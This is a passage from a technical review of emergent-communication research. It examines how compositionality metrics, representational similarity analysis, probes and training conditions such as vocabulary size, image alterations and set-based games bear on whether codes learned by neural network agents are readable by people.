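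The second world consisted of photographs of people, animals and circular objects such as pizzas. The receivers succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. The algorithm found 12 to 25 rules per sender, for images that the researchers describe with 96 attribute values. For one sender, each rule was a whole string that stood for a single value, such as "skateboarding". Vanderplaetse and colleagues call such a language holistic and acknowledge that their method may struggle with it. The method also requires that a symbol never change within a group, so one exception among thousands of messages would remove a rule. In the first world, they reduced this problem by dropping a sender's rarer messages for each combination of shapes.

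### What a list of attributes leaves out

For the four-object game, the measures give the following values. The rows marked with an asterisk use separate letters for each position.

| Measure | What the researcher supplies | The 8 codes for colour and shape | The other 16 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | A distance between objects | 1 | −0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | Attributes | 1 | 0.5 |
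| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | Attributes | 0 | 0.33 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement* | Attributes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tree reconstruction error, additive (0 is best) | Attributes and a way of combining them | 0 | 1 |
| Adjusted mutual information | A phrase for each object | 1 | 1 |
| Concept-Best-Matching* | The concepts in each phrase | 1 | 0.75 |
| Automated Semantic Rules Detection, rules found | Attributes | 4 | 2 |

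If the researcher instead describes each object by its colour and its side of the mixed split, the 8 codes that encode those two properties score 1 on both topographic similarity and positional disentanglement. The codes for colour and shape drop to −0.5 and 0.5 respectively, even though the networks and their messages haven't changed. A high score therefore means that a code is regular in terms of the attributes the researcher chose, while a low score could mean either that the code has no regularity or that it is regular in terms of attributes the researcher didn't list.

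Korbak and colleagues tested this systematically. They wrote nine codes by hand for objects that came in 25 colours and 25 shapes, and scored the codes with seven measures. One code named the colour and the shape, two had no structure, and the other six followed more complicated rules. For example, one had a word for "box" and expressed "circle" as "not box", another used the same symbol for a colour in the first position and a shape in the second, and a third was the sum-and-difference code of Kharitonov and Baroni.

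Six of the seven measures gave low scores to most of the rule-following codes and could detect only the simplest departures, such as negation and word order. The seventh, tree reconstruction error with a linear composition function, gave all six codes a high score. It has no such advantage with four objects, because no additive rule can capture the mixed split. Korbak and colleagues argue that the other measures are based on a narrow idea of compositionality, in which the meaning of a phrase is just the overlap between the meanings of its words. This idea fits "blue circle" but not "good cook", since a good cook need not be a good person.

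Kharitonov and Baroni use a narrow definition of compositionality because the usual one, in which the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and the rules for combining them, is broad enough to include highly opaque languages. In what they call naïve compositionality, no symbol depends on another to pick out an element of the input. A person can read such a language with a simple dictionary, so measures of naïve compositionality are reasonable tests for one easy kind of readability. They should not be used to test whether a code has any system that a person could learn.

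Researchers can compute topographic similarity without writing a list by using the numbers that an image-recognition network produces for each picture. A high score then shows only that pictures with similar numbers tend to get similar messages, and people may not see those pictures as alike.

### Generalising without a compositional code

Chaabouni and colleagues found that success on new combinations does not show that messages have compositional structure, though researchers often treat it as indirect evidence. For example, networks may train on blue triangles and red circles but never on blue circles. If the receiver can still reconstruct a blue circle from the sender's message, it does not follow that the networks have separate signs for "blue" and "circle".

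They used a reconstruction game with inputs that had two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 possible values. The sender's vocabulary ranged from 5 to 100 symbols, and there were always enough possible messages for every input to have its own. In most settings they trained ten sender-receiver pairs from different random starting points. They withheld 10 per cent of the attribute combinations from training and measured accuracy on those combinations only for pairs that exceeded 99.9 per cent accuracy on the training inputs.

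The networks generalised when the world was large. The correlation between the number of possible inputs and accuracy on new combinations was 0.86. With two attributes of 10 values each, accuracy on new combinations was zero, but with 100 values each it was usually high. A larger world provides more training examples, but the networks also needed to encounter each value alongside many different values of the other attribute. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept the number of inputs at 10,000 and raised the number of values per attribute from 100 to 140 to 200, accuracy fell from 92.7 to 66.7 to 22.8 per cent.

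Generalisation had almost no relation to the compositionality scores. Accuracy on new combinations correlated significantly with at least one of the three measures (topographic similarity and the two kinds of disentanglement) in just 4 of 141 settings. With three measures per setting and a 1 per cent significance threshold, chance alone would produce about four significant correlations. However, the test could miss weaker correlations, because with ten runs or fewer a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to count as significant.

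The individual languages are better evidence. In the setting with two attributes of 100 values and messages of three symbols, languages with more than 98 per cent accuracy on new combinations had positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64. A high positional score, however, usually came with high accuracy. Of all the languages with a positional score above 0.5, 90 per cent had an accuracy above 80 per cent on new combinations, compared with only 11 per cent of languages with topographic similarity above 0.5.

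Chaabouni and colleagues examined two languages from this setting, both of which generalised almost perfectly. They shuffled the symbols in some positions across messages and gave the altered messages to the receiver. The first language had a positional score of 0.70. The receiver still got the first attribute right 89 per cent of the time with only the third symbol intact, and the second attribute right 68 per cent of the time with only the second symbol intact. The first symbol was almost useless alone but resolved ambiguities in the other two. A person could write a decent dictionary for this language, noting the exceptions.

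The second language had a positional score of 0.05. When any one of its three symbols was shuffled, the receiver got both attributes right in at most 8 per cent of cases, so each symbol contributed to both attributes and none had a meaning of its own. The researchers could not work out how the language was organised, and they cite their difficulty with such languages as evidence that compositional codes are easier for people to read.

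Later the same year, Korbak and colleagues showed that all three measures in the experiment give low scores to codes built on sums and differences. Shuffling one symbol of such a code would also damage both attributes, so the second language might follow a rule that nobody looked for. The phrase "generalisation without compositionality" is justified only if it refers to compositionality in the attributes that the experimenters chose.

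An earlier experiment by Andreas used a more flexible measure, and it suggests that the finding doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Across his 100 pairs, languages with lower reconstruction error tended to lose less reward on new objects, with a correlation of 0.50. But he also found two languages with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 that earned almost the same reward on new objects, 0.61 and 0.59. His composition function was linear, so his measure could also have missed a more complicated rule.

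Whichever interpretation is right, two networks can share a system that generalizes correctly to nearly all of about 1,000 new cases, while the people who built them have no dictionary for reading it, even with full access to every message.

### Whether the receiver uses the message

Except for the shuffling tests, these scores all describe how the sender's messages relate to its inputs. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) warns that this relation can exist even if the messages have no effect. It distinguishes positive signalling, in which messages depend statistically on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change the receiver's behaviour.

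Lowe and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a game where each of two networks chooses an action and a table gives the payoffs for every combination of choices. The program drew new payoffs each round and gave both networks the payoffs for both sides. Each network could send a symbol before they acted. Lowe and colleagues then calculated speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between a network's symbol and its own next action. With two actions per network, it was 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random symbols, so the networks seemed to be using symbols to signal their next actions.

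Next, they trained new pairs while replacing every symbol with a random one before it arrived, so no message could be useful. Speaker consistency was still 0.20, because each network computed its action and its symbol from the same internal layers. Those layers sorted situations by the action to take, so the symbols reflected the action as a side effect. When a separate network produced the symbols, speaker consistency fell to 0.03.

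To test for listening, they kept each round's payoffs fixed, gave the receiving network every possible symbol in turn, and recorded how the probabilities of its actions changed. They summarised the changes as the causal influence of communication, which is the mutual information between the symbol and the receiving network's action within a round, averaged over rounds. By their calculation, a symbol with no influence scores 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4, the number of symbols available). With two actions the average was 1.408, so the influence was tiny. The value was within 2 per cent of the minimum in 89 per cent of rounds with two actions and in 99.9 per cent of rounds with eight.

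Calculating each round separately matters because, in this game, a symbol may make one action better in some rounds and the other action better in others. An average across rounds could then show no relation between symbol and action, even if the receiver's actions depend strongly on the symbols. Lowe and colleagues also advise against cutting off the messages after training to see whether the reward falls. The reward may fall just because a blank message is unlike anything the network received in training. A fairer comparison is with another pair trained from the start without a channel.

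In a referential game, the warning applies less to the message as a whole. Lazaridou and Baroni note that success in such a game depends on a working code, because the receiver has nothing else to go on. But the warning still applies to the parts of a message. If a sender added a third letter that always gave the shape, and the receiver ignored it, the measures in the table would still count that letter, and a reader could write an accurate dictionary entry for a symbol that plays no part in the communication.

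Interventions can also expose a false dictionary entry. Suppose a code consists of the messages aa, ab, bb and ba, and a reader has decided that a second letter a means "square" and a second letter b means "circle". Changing aa to ab moves the receiver's choice from the red square to the red circle, as the dictionary predicts. But changing ba to bb moves it from the blue circle to the blue square, the reverse of the prediction. The experimenter can run this test without a list of attributes, though a person still has to describe the pattern of changes in words.

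## Examining the categories inside the networks

Different rules can produce the same messages. If a sender uses the same symbol for every photograph of a dog in a test set, the symbol may depend on dogs, on fur, or on the lawns dogs often stand on. Researchers have tried to tell such rules apart by examining the networks' activations and by testing the networks on inputs for which the rules would produce different messages.

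### How far symbols matched human categories

The earliest evidence came from the symbols alone. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) described pilot experiments and warned that networks could succeed in a referential game with a code that does not follow natural-language meanings. Lazaridou and colleagues then checked this with their 463 concepts, which fall into 20 broad classes such as mammals and weapons. They grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each, and calculated the groups' purity with respect to these classes.

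The result depended heavily on the sender's design. The "agnostic" sender could combine the numbers for the two photographs in any way. When both networks received the same photographs, it never used more than two symbols, which roughly separated living things from non-living ones. The "informed" sender compared the photographs feature by feature and used up to 58 symbols. Its purity was at best 46 per cent, while assigning the same symbols at random would have given 19 per cent.

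Lazaridou and colleagues tried to improve the match in two ways. They gave the sender and receiver different photographs of the same kinds of object. In a separate experiment, they had the sender alternate between the game and an ordinary naming task. The table shows the results for the informed sender.

| Training | Symbols available | Symbols used | Purity | Margin over random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
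| Same photographs | 10 | 10 | 32% | 17 points |
| Different photographs | 10 | 10 | 37% | 19 points |
| Same photographs | 100 | 38 | 41% | 23 points |
| Different photographs | 100 | 43 | 45% | 21 points |
| Game plus naming task | 100 | 88 | 70% | 37 points |

Using different photographs raised purity by four or five points, which Lazaridou and colleagues describe as a small increase. But the margin over random assignment rose by two points in one case and fell by two in the other, so there is little evidence that the symbols came closer to human classes.

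The naming task had a much larger effect. The sender learned the conventional names of 100 kinds of object, and the same layer processed the photographs for both tasks. When the target was one of these objects, the sender chose the symbol for its name 47 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance.

Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a pair of networks on a different set of pictures, most of which showed none of the named objects, and asked people to choose the picture that best matched the sender's word. People chose the target 68 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The sender produced "dolphin" for one picture of the sea, and all ten participants chose correctly. The human labels had therefore influenced the code beyond the objects they named. This can help make a code readable, but it doesn't show that communication leads to human categories without such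 labels.

### Comparing the activations of two networks

In the photograph game, the sender and the receiver each convert the numbers from the image-recognition network into activations of their own. Comparing these activations directly would be meaningless, because the tenth number in one network has no connection with the tenth number in the other. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares relations between pictures:

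1. Give both networks the same pictures and record each network's activation for every picture.
2. Within each network, calculate how similar the activations are for every pair of pictures. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. Write down the two sets of similarities in the same order, so that each entry refers to the same pair of pictures.
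4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists.

A score of 1 means that both networks rank the pairs of pictures in the same order. Researchers can also compare one network with the original input to find out how much of the input's similarity structure the network has kept.

The four-object game shows how to interpret the scores. Suppose the input has a separate entry for each colour and each shape, one network's activations depend only on colour, and another's depend only on the mixed split, which groups the red square with the blue circle.

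| Pair | Input | Colour network | Mixed-split network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, red circle | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square, blue circle | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Red square, blue square | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square, blue circle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two mixed-split networks have a score of 1 with each other and −1 with the input. Two colour networks also have a score of 1 with each other, but only 0.5 with the input, even though colour is a category people easily understand. Agreement between networks therefore does not show what they agree on, and a middling score with the input may only mean that they have dropped an attribute.

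The choice of similarity measure also affects what the analysis detects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), which applies representational similarity analysis (RSA) to the concepts of language models, reports that cosine similarity captures likeness in meaning, while rank correlation also captures association.

Bouchacourt and Baroni trained pairs of networks from 100 random starting points. They expected the networks to preserve the similarities in their input, which came from a network trained to recognise objects. In the 96 pairs that learned to communicate, the sender and receiver had an average similarity score of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 each with the input. In the four pairs that failed, the sender and receiver scored 0.39 with each other, and the sender scored 0.58 with the input.

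The version with different photographs was much harder to learn, and only 19 of 100 pairs reached the required 80 per cent success rate. The two networks in those pairs scored 0.90 with each other and about 0.4 with the input. The failed pairs were no closer to the input, so in this version moving away from the input did not distinguish successful pairs from failed ones.

Bouchacourt and Baroni found that pictures of the same concept were less alike inside the sender than in the input. Their similarity, measured in standard deviations above the average pair, fell from 1.94 to 0.57. The cosine similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. These results count against a benign explanation for the low scores, which is that networks that only have to tell dogs from cars might stop distinguishing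 one dog from another, much as people become less sensitive to differences within a category. If that had happened, pictures of the same concept should have become more alike.

These pairs of networks also communicated successfully about random noise, which Bouchacourt and Baroni used to investigate what the symbols conveyed. They gave the sender 1,000 pairs of noise inputs and swapped which one was the target. The most probable symbol changed for more than 99 per cent of the pairs. A sender that described each target by itself, with 50 symbols in use, would give both inputs the same symbol in at least 2 per cent of pairs. The result fits their conclusion that the sender was comparing the two inputs, so that a symbol meant something like "the one with more of this property". Nobody can translate such a symbol by collecting the pictures it goes with, because the symbol for a picture depends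 on which other picture is shown with it.

The problem persists with more recent image-recognition networks. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with three of them, testing one with 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length. In every case, the sender and receiver became more like each other and less like their input during training. The shift was largest with CLIP, which is trained on pictures with text, so starting from features that reflect human descriptions did not keep the networks close to those features.

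Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that topographic similarity, the usual measure of structure in messages, correlated at 0.84 with the RSA score between sender and receiver. A change to the game that seems to produce a more systematic code may therefore only have made the two networks more alike. The researchers hypothesize that structured messages make it easier for the receiver to match the sender's activations.

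They then tried to prevent the drift by adding a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = (1 − RSA(S, R)) + (1 − RSA(S, I)) + (1 − RSA(R, I))

Here S is the sender, R is the receiver and I is the input. The penalty kept both networks close to the input, and topographic similarity went up. But communication was no more successful, and the networks still did better than chance on random noise. They also did no better on Winoground, a set of picture pairs whose captions have the same words in a different order, such as a tree that smashed into a car and a car that smashed into a tree. The penalty preserved information in the activations, but the game still rewarded any message that led to the right picture.

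### Taking away the low-level cues

When the sender and receiver get the same photograph, they can base a code on any detail of its pixels. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, removed many of these shared details by giving each network its own version of every picture, with random cropping, colour changes and blurring. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after these changes, but the brightness at a given point is no longer the same for both networks.

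The experiment was also much larger than the earlier ones. The networks learned to process images from scratch, using 1.3 million ImageNet photographs from 1,000 categories. The sender saw only the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols. The receiver chose among 128 photographs, so random guessing would succeed 0.8 per cent of the time. Dessì and colleagues trained sender-receiver pairs with and without the alterations, and with either separate image-processing networks or a shared one.

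| Photographs in training | Image processing | Success on new photographs | Success on altered new photographs | Success on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 1.9% | 43.4% |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 0.9% | 84.7% |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 65.6% | 0.8% |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 64.4% | 0.8% |

The pairs of networks that trained on identical photographs had the highest success rates, but their codes hardly worked on cropped or recoloured ones. Training on altered photographs lowered success by about ten points and left the pairs unable to communicate about noise. Judging the codes only by success on ordinary photographs would have favoured the ones that depended on pixels.

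Dessì and colleagues also compared the symbols with the ImageNet labels, because a code can pass the noise test without being readable. They calculated normalised mutual information, which is the mutual information between symbol and label divided by the average of their entropies. It was 0.50 for the pair with separate image processing and identical photographs, and 0.58 for the pair with separate processing and altered photographs. For the pair with shared processing and identical photographs, it did not differ significantly from chance.

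A score of 0.58 is only slightly higher than the score of about 0.5 that the sender would get by assigning symbols at random. The test used about 50,000 photographs, so each symbol covered about 24 of them, and knowing even a randomly assigned symbol would narrow 1,000 categories down to 24 or fewer. Another measure gives clearer evidence of improvement. Dessì and colleagues took all the pictures that shared a symbol and calculated how close their categories were in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average closeness rose from 0.08 to 0.18 when the networks trained on altered photographs.

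Dessì and colleagues also looked at random pictures for the nine most common symbols. One symbol seemed to mean birds on branches, another dogs indoors, and another objects that glow in the dark. English has no single word for these categories, but a person can describe each in a phrase. Other symbols were harder to describe, and two overlapped, since one seemed to cover living things in grass and the other mammals in grass. The most common symbols kept similar meanings for pictures from 80 categories that were not in the training data, and the two networks still succeeded 72 per cent of the time on those pictures. These results are encouraging for readability as prediction, but Dessì and colleagues did not ask people to predict the symbol for a new picture. They acknowledge that nobody had yet tested whether the code was clear enough for people to work with.

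It is unclear how much of this readability came from communication. Dessì and colleagues also trained SimCLR, which learns from altered photographs without sending symbols, and grouped the pictures with a standard clustering algorithm. The groups matched the ImageNet labels about as well as the symbols did, with scores of 0.59 and 0.18. Both methods relied on the same alterations, which people had chosen because they usually leave the object recognisable. The alterations therefore gave the networks some human knowledge about which differences between pictures matter, even without labels.

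Training on identical photographs does not always produce a code that works on noise. When Dessì and colleagues trained the older informed sender on unaltered photographs with 127 distractors, it succeeded only 31 per cent of the time on new photographs but performed at chance on noise. They could not explain why this design avoided the shortcut.

### How vision and language shape each other

A sender's image processing can also determine which categories its messages express. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*, using pictures of 64 kinds of object, one for every combination of four colours, four sizes and four shapes. The sender had 64 possible messages, enough to give each kind its own. The receiver chose among three pictures.

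Ohmer and colleagues first trained image-processing networks to recognise the objects, and gave some of them a bias. Normally, the training answer for a tiny red cube puts all its weight on "tiny red cube". To create a colour bias, they moved 60 per cent of that weight to the other 15 red objects, which taught the network to compute similar activations for all red objects. To check the result, they used RSA to compare the activations with a list of the objects' attributes. Even the network without an added bias favoured colour, with scores of 0.63 for colour, 0.10 for size and 0.06 for shape. They suggest that colour is easy to extract because digital images store it in separate channels.

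Next, they fixed the image processing and trained pairs to communicate. They measured how much a message conveyed about an attribute as

1 − H(attribute | message) / H(attribute)

which is 0 if the message conveys nothing about the attribute and 1 if it identifies the attribute exactly. When both networks had the same bias, the average was 0.87 for the attribute they were biased towards and 0.47 for the other attributes. Yet every type of pair chose the right picture between 91 and 97 per cent of the time. Pairs with almost the same success rate were therefore communicating about different properties, depending on what their image processing treated as similar. The sender's bias had more influence than the receiver's.

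Learning a language also changed how the networks represented images. Ohmer and colleagues let the image processing change during the game and paired ordinary receivers with biased senders. A receiver that learned the language of a sender biased towards size came to represent size better and colour less strongly. Across all pairings, the ordinary network's RSA score with the full list of attributes rose from 0.44 to an average of at least 0.52.

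This improvement required the networks to keep training on object recognition while they played the game. Without this training, a language about size still made the receiver's activations reflect size, but the overall match with the attributes did not improve, because the game required fewer distinctions than recognition did. The recognition task used human-defined categories, so the experiment shows that communication can strengthen such categories when another part of training maintains them. Bouchacourt and Baroni's networks had no such second task, and their activations moved away from human concepts.

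### Agents that can reject a label

In another family of experiments, there is no reward at all. Hagiwara and colleagues took a probabilistic model that sorts objects into categories and split it between two agents, as they describe in *Symbol Emergence as an Interpersonal Multimodal Categorization*. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, extended the idea to neural networks that work from images. Both agents know which object they are discussing, but each has its own view of it. A round goes as follows:

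1. Each agent computes an activation for its view of the object.
2. The sender draws a label from the probabilities that it assigns to the labels for this object.
3. The receiver either accepts the label or keeps its own.
4. After doing this for every object, the receiver updates its categories to fit its current labels, and the two agents swap roles.

The receiver accepts the sender's label with probability

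r = min( 1, P(z | φ, w_S) / P(z | φ, w_R) )

where z is the receiver's activation for the object, φ is its description of what the activations in each category are like, w_S is the sender's label and w_R is the receiver's current label. If the new label fits the activation better than the old one, the receiver always accepts it. If the activation has a probability density of 0.02 under the new label and 0.08 under the old one, the receiver accepts a quarter of the time.

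The rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a complicated probability distribution. Taniguchi and colleagues prove that playing the game is equivalent to running this algorithm on a single model that combines both agents' observations, although neither agent has access to the other's activations. *Multiagent Multimodal Categorization for Symbol Emergence* (2021), which extends the game to several senses, describes the objective as predicting each agent's observations. This objective encourages the agents to form categories that describe the objects, since a code that only tells two candidates apart would not be enough.

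Taniguchi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 handwritten digits and 2,350 photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetable, and rotated one agent's pictures so that the agents saw different views. They measured category quality with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when an agent groups the pictures exactly as the human labels do and about 0 when the grouping is no better than chance. They measured agreement between the agents' labels with Cohen's kappa, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

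| Condition | Category quality, digits (agents A, B) | Label agreement, digits | Category quality, fruit and vegetables (agents A, B) | Label agreement, fruit and vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject by the rule | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.92 |
| No communication | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64, 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Accept every label | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.58 |
| One model with access to both views | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

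Communication under the rule improved the categories by 0.10 to 0.13 over solitary learning and brought them close to those of a single model given both views. When the agents accepted every label, the fruit and vegetable categories were worse than without communication, because each agent also adopted the other's mistakes.

These are the clearest gains in agreement with human categories among the experiments without human labels, but the design made the task easier. Taniguchi and colleagues gave the agents ten labels for ten classes, so the agents didn't have to work out the number of categories. The pictures also fell into well-separated groups that even an agent working alone could partly recover.

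Better categories do not necessarily mean that the activations have changed. In some runs, Taniguchi and colleagues did not let the labels influence the image-processing networks, and communication still raised category quality for the digits from about 0.62 to about 0.72. The agents were drawing better boundaries around the same activations. Later experiments in this family also vary in how much communication changes the categories:

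- In *Symbol Emergence as Inter-personal Categorization with Head-to-head Latent Word* (2022), agents that communicated categorised objects better than agents that rejected every label.
- In *Symbol emergence as interpersonal cross-situational learning* (2023), agents that exchanged sequences of words agreed more closely on the words, but the categories were sound in all conditions, including the one without communication.
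- In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), the game aligned the agents' labels for emotional stimuli, but it did not significantly change the similarity structure of their activations, which still depended mainly on each agent's own sensory data.

The last result is almost the reverse of what Bouchacourt and Baroni found. Their sender and receiver had nearly identical activations that had drifted from the input, while the agents in the 2026 experiment shared labels but kept different activations. A dictionary based on the internal categories of one of the 2026 agents might therefore not apply to the other. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) notes that earlier work on aligning agents' vocabularies took successful coordination as a sign of shared meaning, and it treats shared interpretation as a separate question.

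Direct access to a partner's internal states may make messages less informative. *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) used RSA to compare agents' messages with the path of a moving point. The messages matched the path better when agents could only exchange messages than when they had access to each other's internal states. The comparison measures how well the messages follow the path, but the agents might encode the path in a way that no person could read.

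### Why decodable does not mean used

Researchers can also look for a category inside a network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. Dessì and colleagues froze the sender's image-processing network and trained a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted activations, to predict the ImageNet category. Its accuracy was 59 per cent for the pair that had trained on altered photographs with separate image processing, compared with 61 per cent for SimCLR and 76.5 per cent for a network that had trained on the labels. For senders that had trained on identical photographs, accuracy was below 5 per cent, even though those senders were better at the game.

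The classifier behind the 59 per cent figure had access to all the activations at the network's output, while the receiver got one symbol, so the figure does not show that the sender's symbols depend on the ImageNet categories. If a sender in the four-object game has learned to send only the colour, its activations may still contain the shape, because the shape was in the input and nothing in training removed it. A probe could then identify squares and circles perfectly, although the shape has no effect on any message. The networks trained with Kouwenhoven and colleagues' penalty may be a real example, since their activations kept the similarities among the photographs without any improvement in communication.

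The result also depends on how powerful the probe is. If a network's activations give colour and shape as two separate numbers, a linear probe for the mixed split can classify at most three of the four objects correctly. A probe with an extra layer can classify all four correctly, but it might be computing the mixed split itself when the network never does. If a later layer does compute the mixed split, a linear probe on these activations would miss it. A probe can also only find categories that the researcher has labels for.

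Some of what a probe finds may not come from learning to communicate. Bouchacourt and Baroni observed that their networks' activations correlated somewhat with the input before any training, and they attribute this to the ability of even untrained networks to extract useful features from images. A fair test therefore runs the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network. RSA needs a similar baseline. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026), which pairs networks with different image processing, measures the similarity of the two fixed image-processing networks as well as that of the messages, so readers can judge how much the networks already had in common.

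To find out whether a network uses a category, researchers have to change something and observe the effect. They could adjust a sender's activation for a red square until the probe classifies it as a circle, changing as little else as possible, and check whether the message changes. If the message stays the same, the shape was decodable but the sender wasn't using it. If the message changes to the one for a red circle, and the receiver then picks the red circle, the category plays a part in the communication. This adjustment can also push the activation into a range that never occurs with real pictures, so a change in the message is convincing only if random adjustments of the same size don't produce it.

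The experiments on noise, altered photographs and swapped targets changed the inputs. This can rule out an explanation such as "this symbol means mammal", but it cannot identify which part of the activation the sender uses. Ohmer and colleagues came closer by changing what the image processing treated as similar before the networks learned to communicate. The messages changed accordingly, which is good evidence that perception influences the code. But each change to the image processing affected all of the training that followed, so the experiment does not identify which activations a trained sender uses to choose a symbol for a particular picture.

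## Experiments that change the pressure

Researchers can also change the training conditions from the start and compare the resulting codes. This can show that a condition makes categories more readable only if all other training conditions are the same. Several well-known experiments lack such a controlled comparison.

### Smaller vocabularies and less memory

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) designed a game that required questions as well as answers. It had 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dashed or solid. One network, the answerer, received an object. The other, the questioner, received only a task, such as "colour and shape", and had to name those two attributes of the object. Each network sent one symbol per round for two rounds. The networks trained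 on 80 per cent of the objects and were tested on the rest.

The networks reached near-perfect scores in training under all three sets of conditions, but with very different codes.

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used pairs of symbols as labels for whole objects. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant the red filled triangle. On new objects, the questioner got both attributes right only 25.6 per cent of the time.

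Kottur and colleagues then allowed three question symbols and 12 answer symbols, exactly enough for one per attribute and one per value. But the questioner conveyed the whole task with its first symbol, and the answerer used its two symbols together to pick out one of the 16 pairs of values. A symbol therefore had no fixed meaning across tasks and rounds. Performance on new objects improved but was still poor.

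Finally, the researchers reduced the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. It could no longer tell the first round from the second, so an answer had to mean the same thing in both. The questioner now had one symbol for each attribute, and the meaning of an answer depended on the question. The answer "1" always meant blue after the symbol for colour and triangle after the symbol for shape. Success on new objects rose to 74.4 per cent, and a person could predict a whole exchange from a small table of these meanings.

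The last step changed the vocabulary and the memory together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The test also covered only about 13 objects. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019), which reuses the game, calls this setting extreme because the researcher must know the minimum number of symbols in advance and the answerer cannot remember what it just sent.

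A gentler restriction can also help. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017) found that penalising networks for using many different symbols contributed to compositional structure. Such a penalty doesn't require an exact count of the attributes.

### Attribute lists and pixels

A sender also needs to separate colour from shape internally before it can name either one reliably. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, ran two studies with the same kind of game, networks and training but different inputs. The first used lists of attributes, such as having a tail or wheels, that people had written for 463 everyday concepts. The second used raw pixels from computer-generated pictures of single objects, so the networks had to learn to process images while they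 learned to communicate.

With attribute lists, topographic similarity was 0.13 when messages had at most two symbols and 0.26 when they could have ten. In the longer messages, 32 per cent of mammals shared the same two opening symbols, and 36 per cent of vehicles shared a different pair. The results with pixels varied from game to game:

| Game | Candidates | Views of the target | Messages used | Success on new pictures | Topographic similarity | What the messages conveyed |
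|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Same | 1,068 | 93.6% | 0.13 | Mainly location |
| B | 2 | Same | 13 | 93.4% | 0.006 | No clear attribute |
| C | 2 | Different | 8 | 85.7% | 0.07 | Mainly colour |
| D | 2 | Different, with colours and shapes balanced | 5 | 89.9% | 0.06 | Colour |

Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that structured language is most likely to emerge when the networks' input is already structured. The scores are consistent with this, but the two studies used different objects and different numbers of candidates, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to pixel input alone. Low scores can also be misleading. In game D, the five messages sorted the objects perfectly by colour. A person could easily learn this code, but it scores only 0.06 because it leaves out shape, location and floor colour.

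The first study included an untrained pair as a control. The pair did no better than chance at the game, but its messages for similar objects were still somewhat similar. Some of the structure in the trained code may therefore come from the attribute lists and from neural networks' tendency to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, rather than from communication.

The first study also includes a cleaner comparison that changed only the distractors. The program either drew them at random or favoured things that people often mention together in photo captions, so a goat was likely to appear with sheep and cows. When messages had up to five symbols, the median cosine similarity of objects that shared a message was 0.43 with random distractors and 0.17 with realistic ones, so the more realistic game produced categories that made less sense in terms of the human attributes. A sender that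 must distinguish goats from sheep can't give them the same message, but it can safely use one message for two unrelated things that rarely appear together.

### Communicating about sets of objects

In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) argue that the referential game encourages unreadable codes. If the sender only has to identify one picture, any detail of that picture will do. People also use language to talk about kinds of things, as when a parent warns a child about all lions, including lions neither has seen.

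The study compared three games. In each, the sender received some target pictures and some distractors, then sent a message. The receiver decided whether each picture was a target, so guessing would be right half the time.

- In the reference game, all the targets were copies of one picture, such as a particular red triangle, and both networks had the same pictures.
- In the set game, the targets were different pictures of one concept, such as ten different red triangles, and both networks again had the same pictures.
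- In the concept game, the targets were also different pictures of one concept, but each network had its own examples.

A detail that the sender's ten triangles happen to share is useless in the concept game unless the receiver's triangles share it too.

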